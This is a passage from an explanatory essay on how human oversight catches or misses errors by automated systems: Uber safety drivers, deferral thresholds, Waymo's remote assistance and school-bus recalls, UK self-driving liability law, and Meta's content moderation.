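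Safety drivers can also discover new kinds of error for other people to deal with. After taking over, Uber's drivers could mark the event on the tablet as potentially hazardous or just odd behaviour by the software. This works only if someone acts on what drivers learn. After about 50,000 trips along the Tempe route, Uber still had not made its software account for jaywalkers.

The weakness of making a safety driver responsible for catching everything is that her job description stays the same however many other checks there are. Suppose a car gets into 100 dangerous situations that its driving software cannot handle. Factory braking prevents a crash in 80 per cent of them, a second person's warning does so in half of the rest, and the driver does so in 90 per cent of those that remain. If the checks are independent, one situation ends in a crash. With only the driver, ten do. If working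 alone also makes her less attentive and her catch rate falls to 60 per cent, 40 do.

Something similar happened at Uber. Each time the company weakened or removed a check, it still had a driver whose job was to catch whatever went wrong. If Uber had separately listed its safeguards for jaywalkers, the list would have shown that the software did not expect them, the factory braking was off, there was no longer a second person in the car, and nobody was making sure that the driver watched the road. Making the driver responsible for everything made it easy to overlook that catching failures involving jaywalkers now depended on one person's attention.

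A driver's presence can reassure regulators in the same way. Seventeen days before the crash, Arizona's governor ordered companies testing cars with nobody inside to provide a written statement that, among other things, the car could reach a safe state if its software failed. Companies with a person in the car did not have to provide this statement. In *Highly Automated Vehicles* (Sumwalt, 2019), the NTSB's chairman told the US Senate that federal regulators traditionally oversee vehicles and states oversee drivers. He said it may not be obvious whether the person, the computer, or both are in control of a test car.

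A catch-all responsibility is therefore best suited to failures nobody has foreseen, for which there may be no alternative. Green's demand for evidence is more appropriate for failures a company already knows about. Uber could have begun by measuring how often drivers noticed the dummies on its training course, although a trainee who expects a dummy is likely to do better than a driver on her seventy-third lap.

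## Responsible only when asked: remote assistance and takeover requests

A driverless taxi has no safety driver, but its software can send a request for help to a remote assistant, a person in an office. The assistant has no duty to watch the car and is responsible only for answering the questions the software sends.

This is an example of deferral, in which an AI system acts alone when its confidence is high enough and otherwise refers the case to a person. Deferral saves people from checking thousands of easy cases, but it also means that the system's own confidence determines which of its errors a person can catch.

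### When should a system ask?

The simplest rule is a threshold. Let *q* be the probability that the system's own answer is right, *w* the probability that the person's answer would be wrong, C_E the cost of an error and C_A the cost of asking. If the system acts alone, the average cost is (1 − *q*)C_E. If it asks, the average cost is C_A + *w*C_E. Asking is cheaper when:

$$q < 1 - w - \frac{C_A}{C_E}$$

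Suppose a wrongly ranked repair request costs the housing association £200 on average, asking a dispatcher takes £4 of her time, and she is wrong about one request in ten. The software should then ask whenever its confidence is below 88 per cent. If errors cost far more, the threshold would rise, but never above 90 per cent, because above that the software is more likely to be right than she is.

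This rule treats the dispatcher as equally reliable on every request, but she may be almost always right about which entrance a plumber needs and right only half the time about a message in Polish. To account for this, "learning to defer" methods train a model on past cases for which developers know the right answer, what the system decided and what the person decided. The model then estimates who is more likely to be right about each new case. The software might send the dispatcher a booking despite 92 per cent confidence in its own answer, because she knows the building, and keep a Polish message despite only 70 per cent confidence, because she would do worse.

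Both methods depend on good estimates. Software that reports 95 per cent confidence in answers that are right only 80 per cent of the time will keep cases it should pass to a person. Learning to defer also needs records of people's decisions, which go out of date when the staff or the software changes. If a type of error never appeared in the past cases, the model has no examples from which to learn to ask for help.

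### Errors that no person sees

Suppose a model makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases. It defers 500 cases, which contain 120 of the errors, and reviewers correct 108 of those (90 per cent) and miss 12. The other 80 errors are in the 9,500 cases that the model did not defer, which no person sees. So 92 errors remain, and 80 of them would remain even if the reviewers were perfect.

In the model of residual errors, the share of errors that reach reviewers (*r*) is 0.6, and the share of those that reviewers catch (*d*) is 0.9. Reviewers therefore catch 90 per cent of the errors that reach them, but the organisation catches only 54 per cent of the errors the AI makes. A company that quotes the higher figure makes its human oversight sound much better than it is.

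Deferral is still a good use of people's time. A random selection of 500 cases would contain about ten errors, so the model's selection gives the reviewers twelve times as many to correct. Errors are also much easier to notice when they make up 24 per cent of cases, as they do in the deferred group, than when they make up about 0.8 per cent, as they do in the cases the model kept.

Having the model refer more cases to reviewers brings diminishing returns. Suppose it also referred the next 1,000 cases in order of uncertainty, and these contained 30 more errors. At the same catch rate, 65 errors would remain. The reviewers would have three times as much to read, and only 3 per cent of the extra cases would contain an error.

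Reviewers can also change right answers to wrong ones. The model would have got 380 of the 500 deferred cases right. If reviewers wrongly changed 5 per cent of those 380, they would add 19 errors, leaving 111 in total.

The model was right in more than 99 per cent of the 9,500 cases it kept, so its high confidence was justified despite the 80 unseen errors. With that many cases, even a small error rate produces dozens of errors. Someone other than the reviewers has to take responsibility for these errors, or the organisation has to accept them.

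### How remote assistance works

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on seven American self-driving companies, explains that remote assistants give guidance, approve a manoeuvre or clear up something confusing while the software keeps driving. They generally do not steer, brake or accelerate. Tesla is an exception, because its assistants can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

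The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, heard a similar account from developers for their 2022 joint report on automated vehicles. The developers said that assistants do not monitor the car but are receptive to its alerts. The engineering standard that the commissions cite explains the difference with the example of a person who notices a telephone ringing without having monitored it. An assistant might, for example, look through a car's cameras to check that it can safely mount the pavement at low speed to let an emergency vehicle through.

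Being receptive to alerts is much easier than a safety driver's work, and a remote assistant who handles requests from one car after another is less likely to get bored. But an assistant who waits for an alert cannot help a car that does not send one.

### The school bus in Austin

A remote human can also give the wrong answer when the software requests help. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes such a case in Austin, Texas.

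At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two driver's-side stop arms were extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching such a bus to stop and stay stopped. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

An empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle drove past in the lane next to the Waymo car before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus,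 and there was no crash.

The car correctly stopped and asked for help, so this case was more like the 19 right answers that reviewers changed to wrong ones in the numerical example. It was not one of the errors that deferral leaves unseen.

The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, so it is too early to say whether the assistant was careless or whether a competent person with the same view would have made the same mistake. The bus's own cameras showed its signals clearly, but the assistant was not looking through those cameras. The assistant may also have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading, though that is a guess.

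The question itself may have contributed. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The question also asked the assistant to describe the scene rather than decide whether the car should go. If it had been "Should the car wait?", an unsure assistant could have said yes with very little harm.

A wrong "no" could have led to a child's death, while a wrong "yes" would only have delayed an empty car until the bus moved off. An assistant should therefore report active signals on the slightest suspicion, and a company should not rely on a single "no". It could, for instance, require two assistants to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, much as the EU's AI Act requires two people to confirm some biometric matches.

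### What the companies told Senator Markey

Three weeks after the Austin incident, Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. According to Markey's office, every company assured him that its driving system would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its system "can also reject [remote assistance] suggestions if it deems it appropriate". Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

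Markey's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances. A more general reason for doubt is that the software requests help when it cannot settle a question itself, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. If it had strong evidence that the bus's signals were active, it would have had little need to request help.

The assurances may still hold for other kinds of bad advice. If an assistant approves a path and a pedestrian steps into it, the car can detect the pedestrian and stop anyway. Waymo has told regulators that its system for detecting people and avoiding collisions keeps working while a car passes a school bus. A car is probably much better at checking advice against a solid obstacle than at checking what a flashing light means. Dangerous advice therefore includes too many kinds of error for one party to be responsible for catching them all.

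Suppose assistants answer 1,000 questions and get 50 wrong. If cars rejected 80 per cent of the wrong answers, only ten would take effect. But if cars can detect a wrong answer only when it would send them towards an obstacle, and only ten of the 50 would do that, at least 40 will take effect.

The assurances could also make assistants less careful, as people sometimes are when they know a colleague will check their work. An assistant might answer quickly, believing the car will reject a mistake, while the software relies on that answer to resolve its own uncertainty. Each would then depend on the other to catch the error. There is no evidence that this happened in Austin, but the companies' assurances don't rule it out.

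All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request help. Markey's office wants the figure because it would show how autonomous the cars are. The figure would be useful but could easily mislead, because a car that requests help often may be less capable or just more cautious. A company could also halve the number of requests just by lowering the confidence its software needs to act alone. To judge whether a car requests help when it should, regulators would also need to know how many errors it makes without requesting help.

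The report found that only Waymo uses assistants overseas, including in the Philippines. They make up half of its remote assistance workforce and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office argues that an assistant should know the rules of the road where the car is. That seems right for questions about school buses, which other countries treat differently. But the assistant in the Austin case was in Michigan, so keeping the work in the United States would not have prevented that error.

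The companies also differed in latency, the delay between the car and the assistant. Among companies that gave figures, the average one-way delay ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's was 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those overseas. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that no study or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance.

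Latency matters more when a car needs an answer while moving than when it has stopped and can wait. In Austin, an ordinary delay of 150 milliseconds is unlikely to explain the assistant's answer, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove past. Several companies said that a car that loses contact with its assistant will stop safely, typically at the side of the road. This safeguard does not help when the assistant gives a wrong answer.

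### A software error that assistants could not catch

Waymo's cars had already been passing school buses for a different reason. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, describes an error in software dated 20 August 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After a change in how the software predicted what other road users would do, some cars that were yielding to a school bus calculated that they might be in its way. They then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

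The recall report attributes these incidents to the software's own reasoning and does not mention remote assistance. If the cars sent no questions, a remote assistant whose job was to answer them had no chance to catch the error.

Waymo found the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September. In October its engineers identified the cause while investigating a rise in such incidents, and by 17 November the company had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. So there were people responsible for catching this class of error, but they needed weeks to do it. In the meantime, Waymo's cars received 12 citations for it.

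People outside Waymo were watching too. NHTSA opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025 because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Phil Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that most reports came from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depended on someone seeing a violation. A city without such cameras might have had just as many incidents, with few of them reported.

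Austin's school district recorded 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six. In one Austin incident, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend its service in school districts. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its software fixes were sufficient.

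On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. NHTSA stated that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the recall's software update. It will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA has not published the total number of incidents and that a query is not a finding that the update failed.

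Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires a camera or a witness.

The incident of 12 January happened eight weeks after the update, but even a perfect correction of the earlier error might not have prevented it. The update was meant to stop cars from moving off to get out of a bus's way. On the NTSB's account, this car moved off after an assistant told it that there was no school bus with active signals. Because of its timing, the incident is easy to mistake for evidence that the update failed. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), for example, opens its report on the query with that case.

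The two errors need different remedies. Engineers can correct how the software weighs one rule against another and test the result. To prevent wrong answers from the remote assistants, Waymo would have to review their training, the pictures they see and the wording of the questions, or stop the car from acting on a "no" while its own cameras still show a possible stop arm. NHTSA could therefore find that the update worked as intended but that cars still passed school buses for other reasons.

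A later recall shows a similar limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could enter closed freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. In six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, cars drove past ramp-closure signs they had failed to recognise. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo blamed a failure to recognise the construction zone, too high a priority on avoiding other hazards, or both.

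Software that does not recognise a construction zone has no basis for requesting help with it. Waymo's remedy included making more remote assistance available to cars that enter construction zones, but this helps only once something has detected that a car is in one. Waymo also made changes to better identify planned construction zones and keep cars out of them. Those changes could catch the error even if the car does not request help.

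### Liability before, during and after a takeover request

The person the software asks for help may also be in the car. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls this person the user-in-charge, meaning someone in an authorised self-driving car who could control it but is not doing so. The car can issue a transition demand, a request to take over by the end of a set period. Part 2 of the Act ties the person's criminal liability to that request.

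| Stage | What the car has to do | Whether the person is liable for how the car drives |
|---|---|---|
| Before a demand | Drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it | No |
| During the transition period | Keep driving safely and legally while the person prepares to take over | No; a person who takes over early is liable for their own careless driving but not for what the car did before |
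| After the period ends | Cope safely if the person has not taken over | Yes, even if they have not taken over, unless the offence results from the car's failure to cope safely |

The user-in-charge remains responsible for some things throughout. Section 49 treats them as the driver for other legal purposes, and the protection does not cover matters such as fitness to drive, unpaid tolls, or leaving the car illegally parked. It also does not cover someone who deliberately interferes with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it is not authorised to.

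A person who claims the protection must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. This would be hard to prove without a record from the car. International rules for automated lane-keeping systems already require the car to record the time whenever the system is switched on or off or issues a transition demand.

The fairness of this scheme depends heavily on how long the transition period lasts. When it ends, the user-in-charge becomes liable whether or not they understand what is happening on the road. If the period is too short, they may be as badly placed as a pilot who has seconds to diagnose a fault, and may take the blame for a failure that began with the car. The Act requires the period to be long enough for the person to prepare and take control, but it does not specify a number of seconds.

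The Law Commissions did not specify one either, because they found no reliable evidence for a single figure. The lane-keeping rules set a minimum of ten seconds, but some respondents to the commissions thought drivers might need much longer. The commissions expected the company to show that its chosen period was sufficient. They also wanted a takeover demand to use vibration as well as light and sound, so that a deaf person or someone looking away would notice it. If the person did not respond, the car would at least have to come to a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing.

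These liability rules were not in force in mid-2026. The official text, updated to 12 June, gives no commencement date for sections 47 to 49, and the chapter on users-in-charge was marked as not yet in force when the Act passed. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a law firm's summary from late July, reports that much of the Act still depends on further regulations. Some provisions are already in force. Amendments extending the offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts to cover software took effect on 1 January 2026, and most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services followed on 15 May.

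The minister also cannot authorise any car under the Act until a statement of safety principles has taken effect, and without an authorised car there can be no user-in-charge. The government was consulting on a draft of the statement until 9 September.

### When the car makes no request

A liability rule based on takeover requests must address failures in which the car makes no request. Other countries expect the person to notice at least some of these failures. German law requires drivers to take over when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for automated driving no longer hold. German legislators gave important road signs and bad weather as possible examples. France expects users to respond to traffic officers and emergency vehicles. Australia's transport commission recommended that users respond to emergency vehicles and mechanical failure.

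The Law Commissions considered and rejected these approaches. In their view, a car should count as self-driving only if it is safe enough when the person responds to nothing except a clear and timely demand, because people who are allowed to look away from the road will not reliably notice what is happening on it. One of their examples, in a Scottish Law Commission summary, is a road closure sign, which is close to what Waymo's cars missed in Phoenix.

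They also suspected that lists of "obvious" events would be based on what the software could not do rather than on what an inattentive person could notice. A carmaker could then use the list to blame people for the software's failures. This is a good objection to defining any overseer's responsibilities as whatever the machine handles badly.

A burst tyre is the hardest example, because the person can feel it without watching the road. Under the engineering standard for driving automation, the user of some systems should respond by switching on the hazard lights and pulling over. The commissions thought this was too much to ask and that the software would be better able to keep control. Even attentive drivers often panic and brake hard, which is dangerous, and someone looking up from a screen would probably do worse.

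They accepted one apparent exception, that a user-in-charge should react to a small fire inside the car. But so should any passenger, because putting out a fire is not part of driving. They also accepted that a self-driving car need not cope with events as unlikely as a meteor strike or a plane landing on the motorway. Floods and emergency vehicles are much more common, so a car that cannot handle them must recognise this and issue a demand.

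This approach protects the person from an unreasonable duty, but it does not make the car better at detecting its limits, so somebody else has to be responsible for failures in which the car does not request help. The Act would give a company, the authorised self-driving entity, general responsibility for making sure the car continues to drive safely and legally. For journeys without a user-in-charge, ministers could also license an operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems.

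The operator, a company rather than an individual, would have a catch-all remit. An operator in Waymo's position could not excuse the Austin incident by showing that the software had requested help and a remote assistant had responded. It would also be responsible for detecting cases in which the software drove on without flagging any uncertainty. The Act does not specify how, but the operator could use, for example, automated checks, reviews of recorded journeys or reports from the public.

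Authorisation alone would not be enough, because software changes. Waymo's cars had features to avoid holding up buses before August 2025, but they began passing school buses to do so only after an update, so a test of the earlier version would not have revealed the error. The Act would allow the minister to suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation if it commits a traffic infraction. That would give the company a strong reason to look for errors that don't trigger a request for remote assistance.

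## Responsible for severe and disputed cases: content moderation

Social media companies receive far more posts than people could read, so they also let software decide most cases. Moderators get some cases from the software and others from users, who can report a post the software left up or appeal when it removes one of their own. As a result, some of the software's confident mistakes reach a person.

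Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is useful to study because it regularly publishes figures on its moderation. The Oversight Board, a group of outside experts who can overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts, also publishes detailed accounts of how some of those decisions went wrong.

### The path of a post

Software first checks a new post with classifiers, models that sort posts into categories such as nudity or hate speech. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the classifiers leave the post up, take it down or send it to a person. The choice often depends on the classifier's confidence. *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate speech classifiers that removed a post automatically only when their confidence was very high and could send less certain cases to a reviewer.

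If the post stays up, a user can report it. Meta gives some reports priority for human review, and the others may never reach a person. First-line reviewers, whom Meta calls at-scale reviewers, handle large numbers of posts. Some of them work for contractors such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Specialist teams take cases that need more context. Anyone who disagrees with the outcome can appeal to Meta and then to the Oversight Board, which reviews only some of the cases it receives.

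Meta has also limited how much judgement first-line reviewers may use. In an older case, two of them wrongly removed a post that the rules allowed as reporting on a dangerous organisation. Meta told the Oversight Board that it preferred reviewers not to infer an author's intention, and that by default they should remove a post if the intention was unclear. It could not explain the two reviewers' mistake and did not require them to write down their reasons. Limiting reviewers' judgement makes decisions more consistent, but a reviewer who can see that a post is harmless may have to remove it.

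| Who could catch the error | A wrongful removal | A harmful post left up |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Can send a doubtful post to a person instead of removing it | Can detect the post if Meta has a classifier for that kind of harm and has switched it on |
| The author | Knows about the removal and can appeal | Has no reason to report it |
| Other users | Rarely know that the post existed | Can report it if they see it and object to it |
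| First-line reviewers | Can restore the post if an appeal reaches them | Can remove it if a report reaches them and they are allowed to enforce the rule |
| Specialist teams | Can restore a post whose meaning depends on context | Can remove it if somebody escalates it |

### Why appeals mostly reveal wrongful removals

Someone whose post is removed has a reason to complain. In one of the Oversight Board's earliest cases, a classifier had removed a Brazilian Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer because it showed nipples, even though the post was headed "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. Meta then made its software better at recognising such context. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send to human review 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

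When a harmful post stays up, its author has no reason to complain, people who enjoy it are unlikely to report it, and its target may never see it. A Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a coded message that encouraged trans people to kill themselves. Meta's software failed to detect the meaning, and Meta left the post up until the Board took the case. The error came to light only because someone saw the post, understood the code and pursued the complaint to the Board.

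Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, and leaves up 1,000 harmful posts among ten million others. Users appeal 300 of the wrongful removals and 900 of the correct ones, so one appeal in four is justified. Users also report 300 of the harmful posts and 5,700 posts they merely dislike, so only one report in 20 is justified. The platform's errors are rarer among the reports than among the appeals, which makes reviewers more likely to miss them.

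Even if every reviewer were perfect, 700 errors of each kind would remain. The platform could learn about the wrongful removals quite easily, because a random sample of 1,000 removed posts would contain about 100 of them. But a random sample of 1,000 posts left up would probably contain no harmful posts.

A fall in successful appeals is good news only if the platform is still removing the posts it should, because a platform that removed nothing would receive no appeals against removals.

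### What European law requires

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to challenge, free of charge, decisions such as the removal of a post or the suspension of an account. Someone who reported a post as illegal can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must explain its decision on each complaint. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means.

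The Act makes people responsible for disputed cases, but it does not clearly require a person to read each complaint from the beginning. A company could have software draft the answers and an employee approve them, but the approval would do little good if the employee had only a few seconds for each answer.

Article 20 also does not cover errors that nobody complains about. In the example above, these include the 700 wrongful removals that users did not appeal and the 700 harmful posts that no one reported. It does not require a person to take part in the original decision either. Its protection is less certain when a user reports a legal post that breaks the platform's own rules, because the Act's reporting procedure is for illegal content.

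Complaints are also a poor way to find errors that show only across many posts. According to Facebook documents leaked in 2020 and cited by Kayyali, algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77 per cent of the time. Staff who handled complaints could have restored those posts one by one without ever comparing the error rate for Arabic with the rates for other languages. The Act's separate transparency rules may help reveal such patterns if platforms publish detailed enough figures.

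### A scam that first-line reviewers could not remove

In September 2024 a Facebook user posted a video in which an AI imitation of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário promoted an online game called Plinko. The imitation claimed that average players could earn more from the game than from jobs such as teaching. The voice did not match the lip movements, and the download link led to a different game. The post received more than 600,000 views, and users reported it over 50 times.

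The Oversight Board's 2025 decision, *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*, describes how Meta handled a user's report that the video was a scam. Meta did not prioritise the report or the user's later appeal for human review. It removed the post only after the user went to the Board and the Board chose the case.

A first-line reviewer who received the report could not have removed the video for impersonating Ronaldo, because Meta allowed only specialist teams to enforce its rule against pretending to be a famous person to defraud people. The video also broke a spam rule against misleading links. The decision does not establish whether first-line reviewers could enforce that rule, and they would have had to follow the link to notice the problem.

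The specialist teams were therefore responsible for catching this class of error, but the reports did not reach them. Giving first-line reviewers more power would not have been enough on its own, because no reviewer saw the report. They would have needed both the report and the ability to escalate it or use the spam rule.

Meta missed another opportunity when it disabled an advertisement made from the same post. The advertisement broke Meta's advertising rules, but disabling it did not trigger a check of the post itself, which stayed up. The Board suggests that Meta could start such a check whenever it finds that an advertisement breaks the rules.

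Meta reserved the rule for specialists because somebody has to establish that the celebrity did not endorse the product, and because reviewers in different regions might disagree about what counts as a fake persona. The Board accepts that some cases need expertise, but thinks first-line reviewers could have recognised this one. It recommends giving these reviewers a list of signs, such as a voice that does not match the lips.

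The Board also concludes that Meta is probably letting through a lot of scams to avoid removing a few genuine endorsements. It bases this on public reporting, so the size of the problem is uncertain, although its own search found over 3,900 active advertisements for "Plinko app", several with similar deepfakes. Its recommendation seems right for obvious fakes, because a celebrity can appeal the removal of a real endorsement, but reporting a scam doesn't recover the victim's money.

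Meta was still enforcing the rule only on escalation as of its August reply, *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025). It was assessing whether it could enforce it more widely and was developing face-matching tools for reviewers. Software may eventually make the restriction to escalated cases less important. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), a large language model detected celebrity impersonation better in a test than the company's existing software and human reviewers did.

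### Fewer searches for lesser violations

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would focus its software on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, Meta would rely more on users' reports. It would also require more confidence before removing a post. It kept some proactive measures for teenagers, including hiding bullying from them.

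Tech Policy Press reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said there were "too many mistakes and too much censorship". Meta removed millions of posts a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals might have been wrong, which amounts to hundreds of thousands of possible mistakes a day.

Free-speech groups had reasons to welcome the change. FIRE, an American free-expression group, noted that it matched its own recommendations, including fewer false alarms from automatic flagging. EFF (2025), a digital rights organisation, was encouraged that Meta had acknowledged its software's mistakes. It hoped the looser restrictions would apply to everyone, because some of those mistakes had reportedly censored LGBTQ+ content.

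The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that Meta's enforcement could stop in 97 per cent of key areas, including hate speech and bullying. Kayyali called user reporting "anachronistic". Social Media Today later objected that Meta was letting through posts its software could have removed and presenting this as an improvement.

Meta's figures support part of each side's case. They cover wrongful removals and prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts that break the rules. Graphic violence on Facebook shows the largest changes:

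| Period | Wrongful removals | Prevalence of graphic violence on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change in prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10 to 20% of removals, estimated for December | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | US number down by half | About 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | US number down by more than 75% since the effort began | Increased | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
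| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook and under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers labelled the samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Steady, except when a bug briefly more than doubled them | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 9% of removals on Facebook and 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

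The measured prevalence of graphic violence roughly tripled in 18 months, but the change in labelling makes the earliest and latest figures hard to compare. The early increases are more informative. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise to the company's efforts to reduce mistakes, and says the company has since taken steps to limit the increase.

Other categories changed less. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 to 0.07–0.08 per cent of views, which the company attributed to a spike in March. In the same quarter, removals fell across a range of policy areas, as did appeals, restored posts and the share of posts that Meta found before a user reported them. The fall in removals was partly accidental, because a bug reduced removals of organised hate on Facebook.

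These results do not resemble the near-total halt that the Center for Countering Digital Hate thought possible. But prevalence does not fully measure harm. A rise of 0.01 percentage points means 100,000 more views of bullying per billion content views, and a post that humiliates one teenager in front of 40 classmates hardly affects prevalence.

The large fall in American mistakes also needs careful interpretation, because Meta reported the number of mistakes, which a company can reduce simply by removing fewer posts. Suppose 12,000 posts break the rules. Software removes 10,000 posts, 8,500 of them correctly, and misses 3,500 that break the rules. Its precision, the share of removals that are correct, is 85 per cent. After engineers raise the confidence required for a removal, the software removes 6,000 posts, 5,400 of them correctly. Wrongful removals fall from 1,500 to 600 and precision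 rises to 90 per cent, but the software now misses 6,600 posts that break the rules.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the posts. Restoring hundreds of legitimate political arguments may justify leaving up thousands of mild insults, but not thousands of threats.

### More AI and fewer reviewers

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would give more advanced AI a larger share of enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. One reason it gave was that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, whereas it had previously covered about 80 languages. Another was that they can spare people the repetitive review of graphic content.

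In early tests, one system found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Another caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. AI also stopped an account takeover by connecting a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would have looked harmless to a reviewer. These results are good reasons to let software catch some kinds of error that people used to be responsible for catching.

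AI was already doing half of Meta's content review by June, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The company reportedly planned to raise AI's share above 90 per cent for certain formats by the end of the year (The News International, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, 2026).

Under the approach in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people would keep the "most complex, high-impact decisions", such as reports to law enforcement and the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Experts would also write the policies, test the AI against Meta's most experienced reviewers and monitor it after deployment.

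In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had gone badly. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the newspaper's account of "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, the employees said that the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 per cent more violations.

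Both accounts could be true. Suppose 90 per cent of reviewers' mistakes concern posts in widely used languages and 10 per cent concern posts in other languages. If AI makes 20 per cent fewer mistakes than reviewers in the first group and 50 per cent more in the second, it makes 13 per cent fewer overall, but moderation still gets worse for users of the other languages. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* raises a similar concern about cuts to safety teams, because online abuse in the region has sometimes led to persecution offline.

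Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits large language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11 per cent in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. But graphic violence increased on Facebook and Instagram over the same period.

Meta has also begun to use AI to help measure prevalence, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). This could make the measurements faster and more consistent. But if the measuring model misses the same coded threats as the enforcing model, the threats will stay up and prevalence will look lower than it is. Meta can guard against this by having people label some samples without seeing the AI's answer.

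### Who decides what is severe?

Meta used severity in two ways. In January 2025 it ranked violations by the harm a post could do. In March 2026 it reserved decisions for people partly based on the action Meta was about to take, such as permanently disabling an account. A convincing scam is severe by the first standard, but if the software misses it and nobody reports it, Meta won't consider disabling the account, so a person won't have a decision to make.

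A severe category also does not guarantee that anyone treats a particular post as severe. Fraud was among Meta's priorities, yet the Ronaldo video was reported over 50 times without reaching a reviewer. In the Polish case, the software would have had to understand the coded message to recognise how serious the post was. Meta also uses language models to remove posts from review queues when the models are highly confident that the posts break no rules. This saves reviewers' time, but if a model wrongly clears a severe post, the post leaves the queue where a reviewer might have caught it.

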